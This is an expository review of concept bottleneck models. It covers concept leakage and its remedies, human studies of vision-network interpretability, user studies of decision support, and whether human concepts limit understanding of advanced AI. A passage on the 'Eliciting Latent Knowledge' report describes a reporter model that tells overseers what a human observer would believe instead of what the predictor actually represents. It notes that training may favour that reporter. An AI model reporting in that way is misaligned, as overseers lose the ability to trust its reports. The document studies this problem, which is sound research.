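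Leakage can also turn a correct intervention into a harmful one. Suppose a user sees the value 0.6, checks that the named coin shows 1, and enters 1. The value is now above 0.75, so the model's answer changes from right to wrong. If she does this for every picture, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

### Concepts that have nothing to do with the task

Joint training is a likely cause of leakage because it lets errors in the answer change the concepts, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. Since both concepts were always absent, accuracy should have been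 50%, but it was 69%.

The probability a network assigns to a digit being a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it can get a higher score even though neither is a 4. The scores for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and those positions alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

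Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and counted every image on one side of a plane as having that "concept". The task was again to separate odd from even digits, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from decimal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
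| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task, especially when there are many concepts. On another artificial task, accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts and 95.9% with the predicted scores. Squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The concepts were the same, so this drop came from a design choice.

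A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had units for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts determine the label half the time and leave even odds otherwise, so a model using only them can reach at most 75% accuracy. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, but a network given the true values also reached 75%.) The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Adding a third, unlabelled unit did not solve the problem, because that unit did not reliably learn the missing concept.

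### One knee concept that holds most of the grade

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the knee X-ray model ten times, each time with only one of its ten concepts. For comparison, they fitted a predictor of the grade to the radiologists' own score for that concept. The table gives the error in the predicted grade, with the ten single-concept results averaged.

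| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' scores | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model was nearly as accurate with only a tenth of its concepts, so its single unit, whatever its name, must have carried much of the information needed for the grade. The sequentially trained model did slightly better than the radiologists' scores allowed, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that some leakage occurs even when the concepts are trained without the label.

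Margeloiu and colleagues also checked whether concept detectors rely on the part of the picture that the concept names. On the bird photographs, the saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three kinds of map for "leg color" highlighted the leg. The independently trained model behaved the same way, so the reward for naming the species cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is that the concepts were labelled per species, so a detector can recognise the species from any part of the body and still get the leg color right.

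Saliency maps can miss cues that a network uses, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect the maps may not suit bottleneck models. The drop in concept accuracy in Saralajew and colleagues' patch networks suggests the same, although smaller patches also make the named part harder to see.

### Rounding the concepts, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the final layer. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares such "hard" models with "soft" ones that pass on probabilities. The table shows the bird results. A concept list counts as right only if all 112 concepts are right.

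| Model | Whole concept list right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with λ = 0.01, the value Margeloiu and colleagues took from the original 2020 experiments, almost never predicted all 112 concepts correctly, yet it identified the species as well as the others did. Requiring every concept to be right is a strict test, because a model that gets 97% of concepts right, with independent errors, would pass only 3% of the time. Correcting the concepts gives clearer evidence. As the researchers replaced predictions with true values, the jointly trained soft models quickly got worse and the hard ones improved.

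Ordinary hard models lose accuracy partly because they predict each concept separately. If a blurry animal has either fur or scales, separate predictions of 50% each imply a 25% chance that it has both. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, each from the image and the concepts already chosen:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*c*₂ | *x*, *c*₁) × *p*(*c*₃ | *x*, *c*₁, *c*₂) × …

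Once the model has chosen "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. A user's correction can also change the concepts predicted before it. The model draws 200 possible lists of concepts, sets the corrected concept to the user's value in each, and weights each list by how probable the correction was given the concepts before it. If a user enters "scales", the lists with "fur" get almost no weight.

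By Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, training takes about six times as long as for an ordinary hard model on a hospital dataset and twice as long on the birds. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a later method by Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) that captures the correlations with a single joint distribution instead of predicting the concepts one by one.

The two figures for the autoregressive model, 81.4% and 81.7%, are suspiciously close. Because the labels are assigned per species, getting all 112 right is almost the same as identifying the species, so the network may well recognise the bird first and then fill in its list. Each value would be a clear yes or no, but "has a red leg" would mean something closer to "belongs to a species with red legs". Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts likewise gave 78% accuracy in yes-or-no form. *Eliminating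 Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak information.

### Penalties on what a unit may carry

Other remedies are meant to keep extra information out of each unit during training. Concept whitening, for example, removes the correlation between units. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on digits and could still predict any of three concepts from any of the units. One reason is that two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. If *a* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *a* and *a*² are uncorrelated, although *a* determines *a*².

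Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training only makes a unit predict its concept and doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. They add a penalty on information in each unit that isn't relevant to its concept. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report that Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages over many runs, gives soft predictions without leaked information.

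Methods that penalise leakage have the same limit on accuracy as hard concepts. If the concept list is incomplete, a penalty that works must lower accuracy to what the listed concepts support. So a penalised model that keeps its full accuracy on an incomplete list is still leaking.

### Replacing the concept list with a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector of concepts with ordinary text. A frozen vision-language model writes three to five captions for each picture from a prompt asking for visible attributes. A program then replaces class names and group words with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier, RoBERTa, learns to name the class from the captions alone. The classifier's errors cannot change how the captions are written.

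This model identified 76.9% of the birds, 81.1% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 73.9% of ImageNet pictures. The best image-based bottlenecks in the comparison reached 86.7%, 92.5% and 83.7%, though they use different underlying networks. On flowers, the caption model reached 84.2%, while a bottleneck using CLIP-style image features reached 99.2%.

To find the phrases that matter for a class, the researchers deleted each candidate phrase from a caption and recorded how much the score for the class fell. They also tested corrections on the 20 bird species the model confused most often. Adding the top phrase for the correct species to each caption raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the classifier responds to the text, but the researchers used the right answer to choose each phrase, and a user would have only the picture.

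Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, but the main experiments do not measure leakage. The classifier's errors do not influence the captions, which removes the incentive to leak. However, information still leaked in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test, where there was no such incentive either. Captions can also hold a lot of extra information. If a caption model that recognises a bird tends to choose between two equally suitable adjectives according to the species, each choice can carry up to one bit, and eight choices are enough to distinguish 200 species. The classifier could learn this pattern even if every word were true of the picture. One way to check would be to have another program paraphrase the captions. If the classifier stayed accurate, it would probably be relying on what the words mean.

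### Corrections on unfamiliar pictures

Corrections should be most useful when the input differs from the training data, because networks make more errors on such inputs, but leakage can prevent the corrections from working. In a concept embedding model, setting "white wings" to present selects a vector that the network has computed from the image. Suppose that vector is near (2, 1) for ordinary photographs but (−3, 5) for a photograph taken in fog. The user's correction is right, but the final layer receives a vector unlike any in its training data.

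*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) studies interventions under distribution shift. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 summary of the work says that leakage may severely reduce the effect of these interventions. The paper's model, MixCEM, splits each concept's representation into a part aligned with the concept and a residual. A hard model without a side channel avoids the problem differently, because once a person has corrected every concept, its answer depends only on the corrected list and fog in the photograph no longer matters. A model that gains accuracy from leaked information on familiar pictures may therefore respond worse to human corrections on unfamiliar ones.

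### Is leakage a defect?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, since real concept lists are almost always incomplete. He calls leakage benign if the representation keeps the information that the listed concepts lack, and the information about each listed concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a second task loss, computed with all the concepts set to their true values. The final layer then has to use the true concepts where they help and other information only for what they lack. The second loss increased the training time of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

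With this loss, the bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units responded well to corrections. Its concept predictions were about as good as those of a strict bottleneck (a score of 93.7 against 93.9, where 50 is chance). On average, the two models had 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in common, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, they had 2.0 in common.

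This is good evidence that corrections can still work despite leakage, but weaker evidence that a person can read the model. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can together decide an answer. The unnamed units evidently matter a great deal, since the model was 26 points more accurate than the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. But a strict model computes its prediction from the listed concepts alone, so they explain the prediction even when it is wrong, though they cannot explain the true label. He also sets aside the worry that leaked information may include spurious cues, because all neural networks can learn these. In a bottleneck, though, such a cue can affect the answer through a unit named after a legitimate concept, and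 a person who reads only the names would miss it.

Leakage is better understood as an expected result of the training objective than as a fault in particular models. Joint training rewards a network for passing any useful information through its concept scores, and the concept loss penalizes this only slightly. The training recipe affects how much leaks, but even a network that never sees the task labels produces scores that depend on more than the named concept. High concept accuracy therefore shows that a unit's rounded value agrees with its name on data like the test set, but not that the final layer uses the unit for what the name describes.

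A separate channel for unnamed information makes the labels easier to trust because researchers can measure how much the model needs it. Havasi and colleagues added 100 hidden yes-or-no units to their hard bird model and defined a completeness score,

*I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply. In the coin example it is 0.31 / 0.81, or 0.38. A user can also ask for a prediction without the hidden units, in which case a small network estimates their values from the named concepts alone. When the researchers withheld concepts from training, the side channel recovered the accuracy that the soft model had gained by leaking. Corrections remained nearly as effective as with the full list, unlike in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' earlier hybrid model, whose unlabelled units were not limited to yes or no.

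## Tests of whether people understand the resulting models

Most experiments so far did not require anyone to interpret a network, and automatic substitutes for human judgment can miss what matters to a person. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) describes a test in which people and a classifier named the emotion in partly hidden pictures. The choice of explanation method, which determined the visible pixels, clearly affected people's accuracy but had a weaker effect on the classifier's. An automatic score could therefore rate two explanations as equally good when people find one much more useful.

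### Predicting what excites a single unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could predict the behaviour of single units in nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least. They then chose which of two new images would excite it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

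Participants were right about 80% of the time whichever network they saw, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Participants did not score higher on networks with better ImageNet accuracy or more human-like decisions. There was some reason to expect newer networks to do better, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which might mean that they rely on features people recognise.

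Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When the researchers tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply. It fell almost to chance when participants learned about the unit from synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts until the unit responds strongly.

The test also has a flaw, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If the images that excite a unit least show corn, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly exciting images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for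 a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

In the original test, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, but subtraction is only one way to correct for guessing. If participants understood a share *u* of the trials and scored at the baseline *b* on the rest, their accuracy would be *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, which makes *u* about 0.57 for both networks. The test therefore does not clearly rank the two.

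### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They also replaced single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on each network's final representation. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already reported that such features score higher than single units on an automatic measure of interpretability, and that directions found by clustering score higher still.

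The researchers took one picture from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and found the three features that contributed most to each network's prediction for that picture. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image.

In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to respond. Let *p* be the share of the image's pixels with a response no stronger than the clicked pixel's, and *m* the share with a response no stronger than the average. The score is

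0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

If *m* is 0.7 and a click lands where *p* is 0.94, the score is 0.9. A score of 0.5 means that the clicked pixel has an average response. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, or 0.4 in this example. Random clicks score even lower on a feature that responds in one small area, because most pixels then fall below the average, so the formula does not give such features a higher baseline.

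In the second task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP scored how well the description fitted the parts of the nine images where the feature responded most. Mismatched pairs score about 0.19. A separate language model scored how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

The researchers tested two networks trained on labels and four foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The table shows median scores from 377 participants, who gave about 13,400 responses. Pointing scores are multiplied by 100. All the networks are the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

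| Network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 (images alone) | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP (captions) | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP (captions) | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

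Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on pointing and on agreement between descriptions. Someone who browses a network's features and feels that they make sense may therefore be wrong about what the features detect.

The result for descriptions was robust to the choice of scorer. With six other models in place of CLIP, ViT-B still came first among the networks of its size and SigLIP still came last. The pointing result was less robust. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

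The choice of images may also favor the networks trained on labels. The sparse autoencoders, test pictures and importance scores all came from ImageNet, whose images are sorted into the kinds of categories these networks learn to separate. The networks might rank differently on street scenes or medical images.

### What went with interpretability

Colin and colleagues then checked which properties of the six networks went with higher scores. The table gives the correlations.

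| Property of the network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at telling which patches belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| How localised its features are | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained agreement with people (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
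| Coarse-grained agreement with people (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained agreement with people (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained agreement with people (DreamSim's judgments) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Reliance on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The paper reports significant correlations only for localised features and for coarse-grained agreement on THINGS. Networks that sorted the world into the same broad categories as people tended to have features that people could find and name, but there was no significant correlation for matching people's finer distinctions or looking where people look. If this pattern is causal, it favors training on similarity judgments, as AligNet does, over training on importance maps, as the neural harmonizer does.

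A localised feature responds in a small part of the image, which gives people something definite to look at. The researchers measured this with

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where *x* lists the heatmap's values at its *n* pixels, ‖*x*‖₁ is their sum and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 if all the pixels respond equally and 1 if only one responds. Part of the link with pointing may be built in, because the same heatmaps supply both *H* and the score for each click. The agreement between descriptions does not use the heatmaps for scoring, and it still correlates with *H* at 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link of this kind, but they looked at single units and used the forced choice.

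Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power. The paper describes its figures as rank correlations, and with six networks and no ties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. The THINGS results fall just short of that. Colin and colleagues also computed more than 30 correlations, so they should expect one or two to look significant by chance. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of localised features from that of coarse-grained agreement.

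The small sample also weakens the claim that task performance and interpretability are unrelated. All six correlations between interpretability and performance on ImageNet or outlining objects are negative, and the strongest, −0.77, is nearly as strong as the THINGS correlations. The data are compatible with either no relation or a substantial trade-off. DINOv3 is some evidence against a strict trade-off. It is among the most capable of the six models, its training explicitly promotes localised features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

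The AligNet experiments also cast doubt on this correlation. Coarse-grained agreement can track interpretability in this sample only if ViT-B ranks high on agreement and DINOv2 ranks fairly low. But before AligNet fine-tuning, DINOv2 matched people on the coarse-grained Levels triplets far more often than a larger network trained on labels did. These results need not conflict, because the networks are not identical and the two groups may have computed similarity differently. Still, the correlation might look quite different with another six networks.

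### Do concept bottlenecks help people decide?

People may understand a feature without being able to use it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bottleneck models help people make better decisions. According to its review of earlier user studies, most assessed whether concept explanations were clear or informative, and only two measured how well people performed with the explanations.

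In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with help from a model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart with help from a model that used concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. The table gives participants' accuracy and the odds ratio. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer divided by the odds without support, adjusted for differences between participants and items.

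| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Model's answer | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

Every kind of support was significantly better than no support, except the model's answer alone for sparrows. But adding the concepts to the model's answer raised scores by only 2 to 4 points, and none of these differences was significant. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, so the best groups scored only 3 points higher than the model.

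The concepts helped more clearly on emails the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time on these emails, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. The sparrow experiment showed no significant difference of this kind.

Participants seem to have understood the concepts themselves, at least in part. Those who could change the sparrow concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones and 5% of the correctly detected ones. For emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept applies, the figures were 22% and 9%. Accuracy on sparrows was 88% when a participant changed at least one concept and 79% otherwise, but on emails the changes made no difference to accuracy.

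About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When they were excluded, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. This may be because more motivated participants were both more accurate and more willing to use the controls. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable gain on emails. But the odds ratio relative to the answer alone did rise on emails, from 1.15 to 1.41, compared with a rise from 1.39 to 1.89 on sparrows, so self-selection remains a plausible explanation for much of the effect.

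Corrections also helped participants much less than a simulation would suggest. With the dataset's own concept values, the sparrow model's final step classified all 59 test pictures correctly. One obstacle was that participants saw only whether each concept was on or off, not the decimal values that make leakage possible. The instructions warned that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers, because the model also used how strongly it detected each one.

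Correcting concepts also did little to improve decisions in an earlier study. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 people with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model that judged whether a skin lesion was malignant. When the experts corrected the model's concept values, the values often became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve. The experts who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

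The same researchers had 104 other people play Blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards as concepts, such as the total of the player's hand. Seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a deliberately weakened one. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

Furby and colleagues also report that players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often (86.7% of cases compared with 77.1%). This is weak evidence of greater trust or understanding, because the researchers counted a player as agreeing if the move matched any answer the model gave, before or after the changes. Agreement with the model's first answer was almost the same in both groups (76.7% and 77.1%). Some players may just have adjusted the concepts until the model gave the move they wanted.

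Each Blackjack group had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The larger experiments by Bogani and colleagues used just six concepts and two possible answers, so they did not test whether people could work with the hundreds or thousands of concepts in the more accurate bottleneck models.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

Colin and colleagues compared networks that had already been trained. To find out whether training a network to agree with people makes it easier to understand, researchers would have to give people the same test on one network before and after that training.

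By May 2026, nobody seems to have tested whether people understand models trained to represent the world as people do. Colin and colleagues wrote then that, to their knowledge, nobody had even investigated the link between human alignment and the interpretability of features. The cost of participants is unlikely to be the obstacle, since they paid about 440 people $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 in total.

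A good test would take a network such as SigLIP and fine-tune two copies, one with AligNet and one with AligNet's control, which learns from the uncorrected teacher. Researchers would train sparse autoencoders on all three networks and pick features using the same pictures. Participants would then point to and describe the features without knowing which network each came from. If only the AligNet copy improved on the original network, the human data would be the likely cause.

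Each network would need several sparse autoencoders. When Colin and colleagues trained a second one on each network, between 50% and 84% of the original features reappeared, and limiting the analysis to these features changed a network's pointing score by up to 3.3 points. Researchers would also need to measure how localised the features were in each copy, because similarity training might change that too.

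Unlike a test of single units, a test of sparse autoencoder features would still work if similarity training rotated the representation, because the autoencoder's directions can rotate with it. Features could therefore become easier to name even if no single unit did.

There is also reason to expect that matching human data more closely won't make models easier to understand. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that compared two ways of representing words as vectors. The two predicted human behaviour and fMRI signals about equally well. But in a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, the one that used sparse vectors with no negative values scored 92.33%, and the other scored 46.33%. Interpretability in that case came from the form of the representation, without a closer match to human data.

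The experiment should also test which distinctions the features still make. AligNet pulls together the representations of pictures in the same broad category, so a feature that once responded to a spaniel's ears might come to respond to animals in general. People would find that feature easier to name, which would raise the score, but they would learn less about how the network tells breeds apart.

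## Whether human concepts limit how far an advanced model can be understood

A model restricted to concepts people already have could lose whatever makes it better than people. If it can also use concepts people lack, the concepts people can name no longer account for everything it does, and people may fail to understand it where they most need to. This dilemma matters for systems that outperform every expert, but hardly at all for a bird classifier, whose answers an expert can check.

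### What the dilemma assumes

The dilemma assumes that a model outperforms people partly because it has concepts they don't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect superhuman systems to widen the gap. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give computing power and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as two other possible sources of superhuman ability. Early chess programs relied on human knowledge and beat people by examining far more lines of play. Superhuman performance alone therefore does not show that a system has unfamiliar concepts.

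It also assumes that limiting a model to human concepts makes it worse. The data-processing inequality supports this when the named concepts leave out something relevant about the input, as most lists of concepts do. Apart from details such as whose turn it is, a list of which piece stands on which square fully describes a chess position, so a program limited to that list could in principle play perfectly. But without further concepts, it would have to calculate much more to find the same move. Using only human concepts can thus lose information or require extra computation. The extra computation also makes the program harder to follow, because a person can check any one step of a long search but not all of them.

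Finally, the dilemma assumes that people cannot learn the model's other concepts. If they can, a model may be hard to understand at first and become easier as people learn its concepts. The best evidence on this comes from chess.

### Whether capable systems arrive at human concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas contains too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything about it that affects distant objects. Any capable system that has to predict those effects should therefore arrive at similar concepts. If the same is true of most human concepts, a model could use them with little loss of performance.

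In *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of the idea, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of information repeated across many parts of the world. Wentworth's theorems are about the repeated information and don't show that a trained network will learn it. Chan and colleagues also pointed out that there had been few experiments. Even if the hypothesis is true, a system could share all our concepts and have others, just as a physicist shares a child's concept of a table and also has the concept of an electron.

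Several lines of evidence suggest that models converge with one another and with people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys experiments that matched representations of images with representations of words using only the similarities within each set. In one, a program that had never seen an image paired with a label sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into their ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In another, a simulated learner given 21 word-image pairs matched new words to new images about 80% of the time, and one given 83 pairs did so about 90% of the time.

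Some researchers conclude that models are converging on a fundamental structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject this conclusion, partly because the data all come from people living in similar conditions on Earth. Two models trained on people's photographs and sentences might agree because their training data reflect the same human choices about what to photograph and describe.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from its internal activations, although nothing in its training rewarded it for resembling human players. This strongly supports some convergence between human and machine concepts, at least where people and machines face the same rules and goal. But AlphaZero may not use the concepts that researchers can recover from it, and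 the result does not show how much it has learned beyond them.

### Does understanding get easier before it gets harder?

Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, conjectures that as models improve they become harder to understand, then easier, then possibly harder again, according to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's views. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models approach human level, their concepts should become clearer. Beyond that level, the concepts may stay clear but become alien to people.

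Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that none of the other networks they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, so the improvement Olah noticed did not continue in vision, at least for single units. Colin and colleagues' scores closely followed how localised the features were, which offers a more ordinary explanation than newer vision networks having already developed superhuman features.

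Hubinger disagrees with the last part of the curve, where understanding declines. He suspects the decline occurs only because the overseer is an unaided person, and that a person assisted by other AI systems might continue to understand more capable models. Such assistance would help only if the AI systems' explanations were reliable.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the more pessimistic view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. He thinks all of a powerful system's concepts may be alien, including its concept of "humans", which could cover things we would not call human. Interpretability would then offer at best "some weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well", and better tools would not fix this. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts, which counts against the strongest form of this view but doesn't settle whether an advanced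 system would also learn a concept like "human", which no rulebook defines exactly.

### The problem of translation

If a system's concepts differ from ours, someone has to translate between them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem ontology identification in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An ontology here is the set of things and properties a system uses to model the world.

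In their main example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model's activations might differ between this case and one in which the diamond is safe, even though the videos look the same. The researchers therefore want to train a second model, the reporter, which reads the first model's activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

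"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a predictor trained to predict video of a room containing a diamond, and a reporter trained to answer questions about the room from the predictor's activations. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. One translates what the predictor's activations represent, and the other answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when that person would be mistaken, which is when the reporter is needed. If the predictor represents only atoms, with nothing corresponding to "diamond", the honest translation may also be much more complicated than imitating a human observer, and training may favor the simpler reporter.

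Concept bottleneck models face a version of the same problem. A unit trained on human labels for "the diamond is in the vault" could learn to detect the diamond or to predict what a labeller would write. Training a network to match human similarity judgments could make it easier to translate its concepts into human ones, because concepts that are less mixed together take fewer labelled examples to identify. But the ambiguity would remain, since a unit of either kind would fit the labels whenever the labeller is right. More labels help only if they include correct ones for cases that would fool an ordinary observer.

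### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach people concepts they lack. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations without specifying them in advance.

To find difficult positions, they took two versions of AlphaZero of different strength and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations of one layer that explained the preference, by solving

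minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

*z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Minimizing this sum keeps most entries at zero. The inequality is reversed when AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something. As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

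Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position. To filter these out, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to a student, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if the student learned it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts whose training curves they show, students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples gave the student as much skill on the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

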